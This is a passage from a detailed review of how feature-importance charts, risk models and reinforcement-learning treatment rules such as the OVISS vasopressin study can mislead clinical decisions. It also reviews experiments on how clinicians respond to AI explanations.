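The 120-minute cut-off depends on which model is used. Joachim and colleagues fitted a second random forest with 24 added interaction terms, and they describe its predicted risk as rising nearly linearly with operating time, which leaves no obvious place for a cut-off. The second model did better on the training data but worse on new patients (0.668 against 0.678).

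The heights of the curves are also hard to use. Three example patients had predicted risks of 34%, 44% and 59%, though fewer than 7% of patients in the study had a complication. Joachim and colleagues label these scores as uncalibrated. Scores this high usually result from giving the two outcomes equal weight in training. If that happened here, the rise in the operating-time curve from 45% to 58% corresponds to a real rise from about 5.5% to 9%, and a surgeon who took the curve literally would overstate the added risk almost fourfold.

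The single hematocrit curve also covers both sexes, although doctors usually diagnose anaemia at a lower hematocrit in women than in men, and 58% of the patients were women. The third example patient, a man, had a hematocrit of 41.4%. Joachim and colleagues describe him as having an "optimization opportunity" because his value is near the zone where risk accelerates, but 41.4% was also the study average.

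Some of the other curves are plainly unsuitable for a protocol, because they show a lower predicted risk of complications for patients with more severe diabetes or recent weight loss of more than 10%. A reader who accepts the hematocrit curve but rejects the diabetes curve is relying on medical knowledge from elsewhere, and could have used that knowledge to set the cut-off.

### From "risk rises here" to "act here"

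Even if the operating-time curve is exactly right, and patients whose operations last more than two hours do have more complications, the hospital still doesn't know how to prevent them. Operations run long because the joint is badly deformed or because something has gone wrong, and telling the surgeon to finish sooner changes neither. Rushing might even cause more complications. The cut-off can't help select patients beforehand either, since nobody knows the duration until the operation is over.

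Low hematocrit is a better candidate because doctors can treat it. But one of the 13 complications is bleeding that requires a transfusion, and patients who start with fewer red cells need a transfusion after losing less blood, which probably explains part of the curve. Treating anaemia before surgery would therefore probably reduce transfusions, but it might not reduce infections or clots, especially if those risks come from the disease that caused the anaemia. The choice of treatment also matters. Iron tablets, a transfusion the day before surgery, or postponing the operation could each raise a patient's hematocrit from 36% to 40%, but the curve has the same value at 40% for all three.

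### Predicting the outcome and predicting the benefit

A treatment cut-off should depend on how much difference the treatment makes on either side of it. Svensson, Hermansson and colleagues (2025), in *Overview and practical recommendations on using Shapley Values for identifying predictive biomarkers*, set out the standard vocabulary from drug development. Let $m_1(x)$ be the expected outcome for patients with characteristics $x$ who receive the treatment, and $m_0(x)$ the expected outcome for the same kind of patient without it. The treatment effect for those patients is

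$$\tau(x) = m_1(x) - m_0(x)$$

A factor is "prognostic" if it is associated with the outcome whichever treatment the patient gets, and "predictive" if $\tau(x)$ changes with the factor's value. A factor can be both. "Predictive" has a narrower meaning here than in "prediction model".

An invented drug shows why the difference matters. The four groups are of equal size.

| Group | Risk of death without the drug | Risk of death with the drug | Deaths prevented per 100 treated |
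|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, no marker | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Younger, marker | 10% | 4% | 6 |
| Older, no marker | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Older, marker | 30% | 24% | 6 |

In a model trained on untreated patients, age would have a mean absolute SHAP value of 10 percentage points and the marker a value of zero. A hospital that used these values to choose whom to treat would give the drug to older patients and prevent 3 deaths for every 100 people treated. Giving the drug to people with the marker instead would prevent 6.

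High risk is sometimes a good guide to benefit. If a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks at every level of risk, it prevents 5 per 100 people whose risk is 20% and 1 per 100 whose risk is 4%. This is the usual reasoning for giving cholesterol-lowering drugs to people at high risk, and it is sound. But the estimate of a one-quarter reduction has to come from trials, and the cut-off applies to a person's total predicted risk, not to the curve for one feature.

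In septic shock, which is sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure, a feature that predicts death may also predict less benefit from a treatment. Doctors treat the low blood pressure with norepinephrine, a drug that narrows blood vessels, and sometimes add a second such drug, vasopressin. High lactate is one of the most common predictors of death in sepsis models. In *Hemodynamic effects of adjunct arginine vasopressin to norepinephrine in septic shock*, a study of 200 patients who received vasopressin, those with high lactate were less likely to respond, where response meant a stable or lower norepinephrine dose two hours later. The study had no untreated comparison group, so it can't measure benefit. Still, a rule to add vasopressin when lactate is high might select the patients it helps least.

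### Earlier treatment distorts the predictions

The invented model learned only from untreated patients, but real records include people who have already had the treatment in question. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes three common ways of handling these people. A doctor and patient need to know the patient's risk with the treatment and the risk without it, which the paper calls "potential risks", and none of the three methods reliably provides them.

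Some models include the treatment as a feature. PREDICT, a New Zealand model of five-year cardiovascular risk, includes blood-pressure drugs. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes such a drug and has a systolic pressure of 120, it predicts a risk of 15%. Changing the drug entry to "no" lowers the prediction to 11%, but stopping the drug would not protect her. As with insulin in the kidney simulation, the prediction falls because the model lacks the diagnosis that led to the prescription, here high blood pressure. A partial dependence plot for the drug would probably slope the same way, and a doctor who took a treatment rule from it would wrongly stop patients' medication.

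Other developers keep only the patients who received the treatment, or only those who did not. Refitting PREDICT on people not taking blood-pressure drugs would again give the woman a risk of about 11%, because untreated people are healthier in ways the model's variables don't capture. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 studies used only patients who had been on the machine, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

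The remaining approach is to ignore treatment, so that the model predicts risk under whatever care the patients in the data were getting. QRISK3, which British general practitioners use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, ignores statins started during follow-up. Suppose a group of people would have a 12% risk without statins and an 8% risk with them, and two-thirds of them start statins soon after their risk assessment. The model would predict a risk of about 9.3% for this group. A clinic that offers statins at 10% would then not offer them to similar people, even though their risk without the drug is 12%. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data arose in the same way.

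van Geloven and colleagues recommend "prediction under interventions", which means estimating a patient's risk under each treatment option the doctor is considering. That requires trial data, or records detailed enough to adjust for the reasons doctors treated some patients and not others. They also want developers to state which decision the model is for and what treatment its predictions assume.

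### A harmful model can look more accurate

Monitoring a model's accuracy after a hospital starts using it can fail to catch these errors, as *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves. In the paper's example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage disease to relieve symptoms, and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it was helping.

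With invented survival rates and equal numbers of fast-growing and slow-growing tumours, the model's record looks like this:

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing | 60% | 60% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing | 40% | 20% |
| Model's AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Among patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more in every hundred die within six months, and the model gets better at telling survivors from non-survivors. The feature-importance chart would also seem to support the policy. If the centre refitted the model on the new patients, the mean absolute SHAP value for growth rate would double from 10 to 20 percentage points, because withholding treatment has widened the gap in deaths between patients with fast- and slow-growing tumours.

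A model that helps patients can also appear to perform worse once doctors act on it. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 30% risk of a heart attack and the other half a 10% risk. The model prompts doctors to treat the high-risk half, which lowers their risk to 15%. The AUROC then drops from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that withdrew the model for poor performance would lose a tool that prevents 15 heart attacks per 100 high-risk patients.

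A calibration check would reveal the radiotherapy model's error, because it predicted 40% survival for patients who now survive 20% of the time. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be well calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it changed no treatments, or changed them only where treatment makes no difference. A model that is well calibrated at both times was therefore useless for treatment decisions.

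The proofs cover a simple case with one yes/no feature, a threshold rule, and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Real practice is more complicated, so the results don't show how often such harm occurs. In the simulations, though, some harmful models had a rising AUROC even when treatment effects were not extreme. This is a reason to measure patients' outcomes, preferably in a trial.

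### A model trained to recommend treatment

Researchers can train a model to produce a treatment rule instead of reading one off a prediction model. Reinforcement learning does this by searching for the actions that earn the most "reward" over time. In medicine the learning is usually offline, meaning the model learns from records of past care and never tries its rule on patients.

The best-known recent example is *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2025). Kalimouttou and colleagues studied when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, because guidelines are vague on this. The model learned from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. Every hour, for up to five days, it had the patient's measurements and two options, to start vasopressin or not.

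The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal of the study, lists the rewards. Each hour of survival earned 1 point, and death subtracted 20. Improvements in lactate, blood pressure and norepinephrine dose earned 1 point each, and an improvement in the SOFA score, which measures organ failure, earned 3. The weights are debatable. In an example from the appraisal, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours gets the same survival score as one who dies there after 44 hours.

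Kalimouttou and colleagues then applied the rule to the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

| | Clinicians | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median SOFA score at the start | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

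Patients whose care matched the rule hour by hour had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The association was in the same direction in all three outside data sets, which is more external testing than most such studies include. But the doctors were not following the rule, so this compares patients whose care happened to match it with patients whose care did not. Exact agreement was rare. Among 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and doctors gave it, only 14% started it in the recommended hour.

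### How easily could the OVISS result be wrong?

Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46. An E-value is the smallest risk ratio that an unrecorded factor would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away the whole association:

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the usual approximation for $RR$ is the square root of the odds ratio, inverted first if it is below 1. Here that is $\sqrt{1/0.81} \approx 1.11$, which gives an E-value of 1.46. The weaker end of the confidence interval, 0.91, gives 1.27, so a factor of that strength would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

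That is not a high bar in intensive care. The data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it, and Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) note in *ABC'S of AI* that antibiotics and culture results were also missing. A team that gives the right antibiotic early may well also add vasopressin early. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that early vasopressin may similarly be a sign of closer monitoring.

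Decisions to stop treatment could create a bias in the same direction. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) notes that doctors often withdraw drugs that raise blood pressure because the patient is moving to comfort care, and that the historical records don't label these cases. If a family and doctors decide against further treatment, the doctors won't add vasopressin and the patient will probably die. In the OVISS analysis, that could count as a death in a patient whose care went against a rule that recommends vasopressin for nearly everyone.

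Several of the sensitivity analyses weakened the result:

- With two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, it was no longer statistically significant.
- It also lost significance when the components of the reward had equal weights.
- With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). The discount factor sets how much a later reward counts. At 0.99 per hour, a death one day away keeps 79% of its weight, and at 0.95 it keeps 29%.
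- After adjustment for hospital and intensive-care-unit characteristics, the odds ratio in the largest outside data set was 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01).

Each change has a benign explanation. For example, longer steps blur the order of events, and a heavy discount reduces the weight the model gives to death. But clinicians have no reason to prefer one-hour steps and a 3-point reward for SOFA over the alternatives, so a finding that depends on those choices is weak support for changing treatment.

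A treatment rule can appear to outperform doctors because of confounding, even when the statistical evidence looks strong. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) trained reinforcement learning models to choose clot-preventing drugs for 44,894 Korean stroke patients, with a reward that depended mainly on disability three months later. One version beat the doctors by 0.0101 on the reward scale, with a p-value of 0.0002 and an E-value of 18.37. Rhee then changed the reward to measure how much better or worse each patient did than their condition on admission would predict, and the advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). The original reward had partly measured how ill patients were on admission. Rhee estimates that the correction also removes about a quarter of any real effect, which is too little to explain the three-quarters drop.

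The high E-value did not reveal this problem because it concerns unrecorded factors, whereas severity was recorded and entered through the reward. OVISS is probably less exposed because much of its reward is for improvement on the patient's own earlier state. But its penalty for death does not adjust for how ill the patient was, and none of its three robustness checks tests for this.

### Can doctors use the top four features as a rule?

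Kalimouttou and colleagues used SHAP to explain when the rule starts vasopressin. The top four features were time since the onset of shock, SOFA score, norepinephrine dose and lactate. A doctor could easily turn that list into a bedside rule, such as starting vasopressin once lactate or the norepinephrine dose passes some level.

Kalimouttou and colleagues tested three rules of roughly this kind. One starts vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, another when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min, and the third when mean blood pressure is below 65 mmHg more than 12 hours after shock began. All three were associated with significantly higher odds of death than the clinicians' actual practice. They also tested starting everyone on vasopressin two hours after shock began, which showed no benefit (odds ratio 1.10, 0.94 to 1.30).

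They did not derive any of these rules from the SHAP ranking, so the results don't show that a rule built from the ranking would fail. The three simple rules were also weak comparators. Murray and colleagues object that these rules are not clinically relevant, because current evidence favours starting earlier, and suggest cut-offs of 2 mmol/L for lactate, 0.25 µg/kg/min for norepinephrine or 6 hours from onset. Rules that start the drug only once patients are very ill will tend to look bad whatever its effect.

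The results show that using the right variables isn't enough. Lactate, norepinephrine dose and time were all near the top of the chart, but cut-offs on them were still associated with worse outcomes than usual care. Any advantage the rule has must come from its cut-offs and the way it combines the features, and a SHAP ranking contains neither.

The two-hour result is harder to reconcile with OVISS. Kalimouttou and colleagues included it as a check that should show no effect, but their rule starts 87% of patients on vasopressin at a median of four hours, which isn't very different from starting everyone at two. If the rule's benefit is real, it must come from fairly precise timing or from not giving vasopressin to the other 13%. Otherwise, the benefit may partly reflect differences between the patients.

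### What has happened since OVISS

The published responses are mainly critical appraisals, and no one appears to have published a direct replication. Two of the outside data sets are open to researchers, but The Bottom Line notes that the paper's data-sharing statement reads "Data available: No". Its reviewer also warns that the algorithm could choose actions that doctors never took in a given situation, with no penalty, but is enthusiastic about testing such a system on real patients under human supervision. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said that OVISS doesn't show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, attributes the higher mortality of patients who start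 vasopressin at high norepinephrine doses to how ill they already were, not to the exact timing.

Trials give OVISS limited support. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) for vasopressin and similar drugs, so the OVISS benefit is larger than expected. The largest relevant trial, VASST, randomly assigned 778 patients to norepinephrine with or without vasopressin and found no overall survival benefit. According to *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, patients who needed less than 15 µg/min of norepinephrine had lower 28-day mortality with vasopressin (26.5% against 35.7%). For a person weighing 75 kg, that dose is 0.20 µg/kg/min, the median dose at which the OVISS rule starts vasopressin. This agreement makes early vasopressin more plausible, but the mortality difference comes from a subgroup.

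The 2026 international sepsis guidelines left their formal position on vasopressin largely unchanged, according to ICU Management & Practice (2026), and panel members who use vasopressin start it at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.3 µg/kg/min.

The VASSPR trial tests a cut-off directly. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate monthly, in random order, between starting vasopressin when norepinephrine reaches 0.1 µg/kg/min and waiting until it reaches 0.4 (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025, *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*). The planned enrolment of about 2,050 patients gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall in 28-day mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. BiotechHunter's copy of the registry entry, *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, lists July 2026 as the completion date for the main data collection, and the results do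 not seem to be out yet. VASSPR won't test the OVISS rule, but it will test whether starting early is better on average.

Researchers are still deriving sepsis treatment policies from past patient records. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, trained a model on 3,070 patients to choose daily steroid doses. It recommended steroids less often than doctors gave them, and its estimated value was 1.94, against 1.84 for the doctors' decisions. They also ran SHAP on the policy and rightly say that the results explain the policy and are not evidence of causal treatment effects.

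However, the estimated values don't match the reward. Survival earned +1 and death −1, and 38.6% of the patients died, so the doctors' average should be about 0.23 plus small bonuses for improvement. Either the reported values are on a different scale or the evaluation greatly overestimates the value of both policies. The study also excluded everyone who had no record of steroid treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues warn about this kind of restriction, and it makes the study an awkward basis for advice to withhold steroids.

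*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (November 2026) uses a language model and reports a value 0.214 above that of clinicians (0.091 to 0.300), again on past patients. The system writes its reasons only after it has selected the treatment, so that the explanation can't influence the choice. A doctor who finds the explanation persuasive has therefore learned little about why the system chose that treatment.

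### Ranking the factors that predict benefit

SHAP can explain any model that produces a number, including one that estimates a treatment effect. Svensson and colleagues give a practical guide to doing this with randomised trial data. The simplest approach, called a T-learner, fits one model to treated patients and another to untreated patients, then subtracts the second prediction from the first to estimate $\tau(x)$ for each patient.

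For the invented drug, the subtraction takes age from first place to zero and leaves the marker as the only bar on the chart. Age has attributions of 10 points up or down in both models, so these cancel. The marker has attributions of 3 points up or down in the treated model and none in the untreated one, so all of its importance remains.

More elaborate methods combine several models, which leaves no single model for SHAP to explain. Svensson and colleagues therefore train one more model to reproduce the estimated treatment effects from the patients' characteristics, and compute SHAP values for that model. This works with any method of estimating effects and takes less computing, but the chart then describes a model that only approximates the estimated effects.

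This improves on an ordinary chart because the ranking concerns the size of the benefit, which is what a treatment cut-off depends on. A randomised trial also assigns treatment by chance, so doctors' reasons for treating some patients can't distort the estimates. The top-ranked factors don't have to be causes. If patients with a certain marker benefit more, a doctor can use it to choose whom to treat, whether or not it is what makes the drug work. Changing the marker, however, would increase the benefit only if the marker affects how well the drug works. In observational records, such as those behind OVISS, confounding is again a problem because doctors chose whom to treat.

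The main obstacle is the amount of data. No one can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment, so nobody can check a single patient's estimated effect against the truth. Differences in benefit between groups are also much harder to detect than the average benefit. If a trial's patients split into two equal groups, the estimated effect in each group has twice the variance of the overall estimate, and the difference between the two has four times the variance. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes about four times as many patients.

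In VASST, mortality among patients with less severe shock was 9 percentage points lower with vasopressin, but the evidence that the drug's effect differed by severity was weak (p = 0.10). A treatment-effect model fitted to the trial's 778 patients might well rank norepinephrine dose first, but a model fitted to a repeat of the trial might rank a different variable first.

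## What do clinicians do when they are shown explanations?

The limits of feature charts would matter less if clinicians noticed and adjusted for them. Researchers have tested how clinicians respond to explanations, mostly with written cases or medical images, and mostly with explanations of single predictions.

### An experiment with a deliberately biased model

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each clinician judged two cases unaided, three with estimates from a reasonably accurate model and three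 with estimates from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations along with the estimates and 231 to see the estimates alone.

Each explanation was a heatmap for a single case, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used most. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted the bones, which lose density with age, instead of the lungs.

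| | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from unaided, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 73.0% | |
| Accurate model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Accurate model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 11 points, far more than the accurate model raised it, and heatmaps recovered only about 2 of those points. This recovery was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points), so the heatmaps might have lowered accuracy slightly more or reversed more than half of the loss. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it even though the heatmap highlighted the bones.

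A SHAP chart might have exposed this bias better, because it would have labeled its longest bar "age." But pneumonia is more common in old people, so many doctors would probably have found that bar reassuring.

### When explanations help

Other experiments have had mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen measured whether explanations changed how well clinicians performed with a model. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. The review counted anything meant to clarify a model's advice as an explanation. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

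The results are clearer when correct and incorrect advice are considered separately. In two studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept correct advice, and in two, clinicians trusted the model less when it explained incorrect advice. Both effects are desirable, but in three studies explanations made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect advice.

Whether it helps to persuade clinicians to follow a model more often depends on how often the model is right when they disagree with it. Suppose a clinician and a model disagree about 20 patients and the model is right about 12 of them. A clinician who sides with the model half the time, without knowing which cases it has right, will be right about 10 patients on average. If a convincing explanation leads the clinician to side with the model three-quarters of the time, that average rises to 11. If the model is right about only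 6 of the 20, the same explanation lowers the average from 10 to 8.

Experienced clinicians may be somewhat less easily misled. In two of the studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed, experts were less likely than non-experts to follow incorrect advice. In another, explanations helped experts when the model was uncertain but did not help non-experts. Experience does not fully protect clinicians, though. In one study, the experts who rated explanations as useful performed worse.

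Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers stop trying to raise trust in general and aim for "appropriate trust", where clinicians accept a model's advice only when they should. This requires explanations that help clinicians tell good advice from bad, which is much harder than making the advice more convincing.

### Ten clinicians and one model

An average result can hide large differences between clinicians. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Each judged 65 images unaided, then 65 with the model's estimates, then 65 with estimates and explanations, with at least a day between rounds. The explanations matched parts of each image to parts of the images the model was trained on.

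The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with the model's estimates, and 14.3 days with both estimates and explanations. The improvement from adding explanations was not statistically significant. Six clinicians did better with explanations than with estimates alone, and four did worse.

| Change in average error once explanations were added | The clinician's comment on the explanations |
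|---|---|
| 7.1 days better | Showed which area the model was looking at, which improved trust and understanding |
| 0.2 days better | Very confusing, because the highlighted areas often had nothing to do with the image |
| 4.4 days worse | Took away any interest in what the algorithm thought |
| 4.6 days worse | Interesting to see how the AI reached its conclusion |

Agreement with the model changed just as unevenly. One clinician's agreement rose from 49% of its estimates to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Nicolson and colleagues found no factor, such as age, experience or attitudes to AI, that predicted who would benefit. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped did tend to improve more. Explanations made the group slightly more confident but had no significant effect on stated trust or on how far clinicians moved towards the model's estimates.

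The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying its estimates, even when they had explanations. In the last round, they failed to move towards a better estimate about twice as often as they moved towards a worse one. One clinician wanted no explanation beyond proof that the algorithm was accurate, a view that some researchers share.

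Ten people are too few to show how common each reaction is. The task was also unfamiliar, because sonographers normally measure the head instead of judging fetal age by eye, so practice could account for some of the improvement between rounds. The study is still good evidence that a hospital can't assume its staff will all respond to an explanation in the same way.

### SHAP plots and plain-language explanations

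At least one controlled study has compared raw SHAP plots with explanations designed for clinicians. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians deciding which blood products to prescribe before an operation. According to *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), the explanations designed for clinicians scored higher on acceptance, trust and usability. Higher acceptance is useful if the model is good, but with a poor model, a clearer explanation could do more harm than a SHAP plot that clinicians don't understand.

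Other work suggests that the units of an explanation matter as much as the wording. *CHiRPE* (2026), which explains predictions made from clinical text, compared the usual word-by-word SHAP displays with several new formats. Clinical experts rated a plot of whole symptoms with a short written summary the most interpretable. This supports grouping related features, as Caraker and colleagues recommend. However, some participants in other studies preferred tables and graphs to paragraphs.

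Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, tested whether explanations change what clinicians think about a patient. They showed 39 nurses and physicians five invented patients, all flagged by a model as at high risk of deterioration. For each patient, the participants listed the five features that best showed the patient was at risk. They could then revise the list after seeing each of three types of explanation: attributions, a what-if explanation (also called a counterfactual) showing which changes in the record would lower the prediction, and a rule listing conditions that were enough to produce it.

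All three types of explanation influenced the participants' lists and raised their stated trust in the model, and attributions had the strongest effects. Participants were asked about the patient, but they changed their answers based on explanations of the model. That may be harmless when the model is right. The experiment could not show whether participants would have resisted a wrong prediction, because an experienced clinician had checked that all five patients looked high-risk.

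### Why a high rating is not understanding

Clinicians view average feature-importance charts favorably when asked for their opinion. Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, interviewed ten cardiologists and internal medicine physicians for half an hour each about models of heart disease. The clinicians looked at three patient cases and rated the usefulness of several kinds of explanation from 1 to 5.

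| Explanation | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Average SHAP chart | 4.5 |
| What-if statement | 4.2 |
| LIME (a simple model fitted around one prediction) | 3.1 |

The clinicians also saw waterfall charts for the individual patients, but the paper gives no separate rating for those. The average chart was the same for all three patients, so it could not show how they differed.

One clinician praised the chart because it "clearly highlights the most important risk drivers". The clinician was mistaken, because a feature can have a long bar without affecting anyone's risk, as insulin did in the kidney simulation.

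The what-if statement was that reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease the patient's risk by 15%. Clinicians liked it because they could act on it, and one said, "I can tell the patient what to change." In this case the advice is sound, because trials have shown that lowering cholesterol prevents heart attacks. But the 15% came from changing a number in the patient's record and running the model again. The same procedure would have favoured stopping insulin in the kidney example, and a clinician could not tell from the wording of the two statements that one is good advice and the other is dangerous.

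Researchers could easily add a comprehension test to such a study, since a clinician could rate the *E. coli* chart 5 out of 5 and still misunderstand it. They could show clinicians the chart and ask whether the bar for sedative use means that stopping sedation would lower a patient's risk, whether the third-ranked feature must matter more than the sixth for the next patient, and whether a feature missing from the chart can be ignored. The correct answer to all three is no.

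Interviews suggest that misunderstandings are common even after some instruction. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that warns of sudden worsening in heart failure. Each participant saw a SHAP chart, a what-if table and a simple rule, all for the same patient, with a brief introduction to each.

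Twelve of the 15 participants ranked the SHAP chart first. But seven were unsure about some part of it, such as the axis labels or units, and one cardiologist said they did not know what a SHAP value is. Six mistook the three alternative scenarios in the what-if table for measurements of the patient over time. Haas and colleagues note that few participants asked in detail about SHAP values, and suggest that extensive technical training may not always be necessary. That seems too optimistic, since people who misunderstand a chart usually don't know they need to ask.

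Some participants were ready to act on the explanations. One cardiologist would have considered the SHAP chart when choosing drug doses, and would have investigated anaemia or iron deficiency. Investigating a low haemoglobin is reasonable whatever the chart shows, but the chart contains no information about doses. In the what-if table, a higher haemoglobin went with a lower predicted risk, and another cardiologist warned that someone might give a transfusion to raise it, which "wouldn't be the right step". The model was trained on 173 laboratory records, and Haas and colleagues say it isn't fit for clinical use.

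Clinicians may be more willing to act on a chart because it is easy to read. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians compared SHAP with two other ways of explaining predictions of which patients would need to go into hospital. Haas and colleagues report that the clinicians found explanations more actionable when they were easier to understand, and preferred SHAP for its simplicity. But being easy to read doesn't make a chart's top feature any more likely to cause the outcome.

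Many papers report clinicians' opinions of explanations but not how explanations change their decisions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that SHAP-based reports increased their trust in a model that detects abnormal heartbeats, and the paper calls the survey a strong validation of the method. The cardiologists rated example reports and made no diagnoses, so the survey can't show whether their trust would have fallen when the model was wrong. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* is more careful. Five clinicians gave its SHAP explanations average scores between 3.60 and 4.60 out of 5, and the paper warns against treating these scores as evidence of clinical benefit.

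Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 heart studies in which almost half did not evaluate their explanations at all, and only 11% asked health professionals for feedback. Researchers who do ask about understanding usually ask clinicians whether they feel they understand. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, adding explanations to a model's output did not significantly improve clinicians' satisfaction, trust or sense of understanding how the model had reached its recommendation.

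### Following a bad model and dismissing a good one

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. An explanation should reduce it by giving the clinician something to check, but it can also make the advice look already checked. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation creates trust even when the advice is wrong. Haas and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists who saw heatmaps were more accurate than those who saw only the model's output, but overruled the model less often when it was wrong.

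Average charts are probably riskiest when clinicians are busy, because a clinician can see lactate at the top and feel reassured in a second or two, without taking the time to check the chart against the patient.

**Confirmation bias** is the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 interview and focus-group studies with hospital staff. In nine of them, clinicians wanted explanations mainly to check the model's output, and they were more willing to accept predictions that agreed with their own knowledge. In one of the studies, developers hoped to learn something new from the explanations, while clinicians used them to confirm what they already knew.

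Ten of Haas and colleagues' 15 participants said that the SHAP chart fitted their experience. Its longest bar was for NT-proBNP, a blood marker that rises when the heart is under strain, and one cardiologist said, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." But the model was trained on cases that doctors had recorded as worsening heart failure, and doctors use NT-proBNP to make that diagnosis. The model had partly learned how doctors already reason, so the participants' agreement is weak evidence that it can warn them of anything new.

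Some developers present this kind of agreement as a strength of their models. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features* describes a model for detecting thickened heart muscle. The paper says that average importance rankings build trust by letting clinicians verify that the model's logic fits medical knowledge, but insulin would also have passed that check.

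**False dismissal** is the opposite error, in which a clinician ignores a model that is right. Some people distrust algorithms in general, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that this can harm clinical performance just as over-reliance can. An unfamiliar explanation can also lead clinicians to dismiss a model. In one of the studies Van Dort and colleagues reviewed, a clinician said that if an algorithm kept pointing to an unknown biomarker, it would be hard to tell whether the system was wrong or had found something doctors had missed. In another study, physicians who could not understand the reasons for a recommendation went back to their own assessment.

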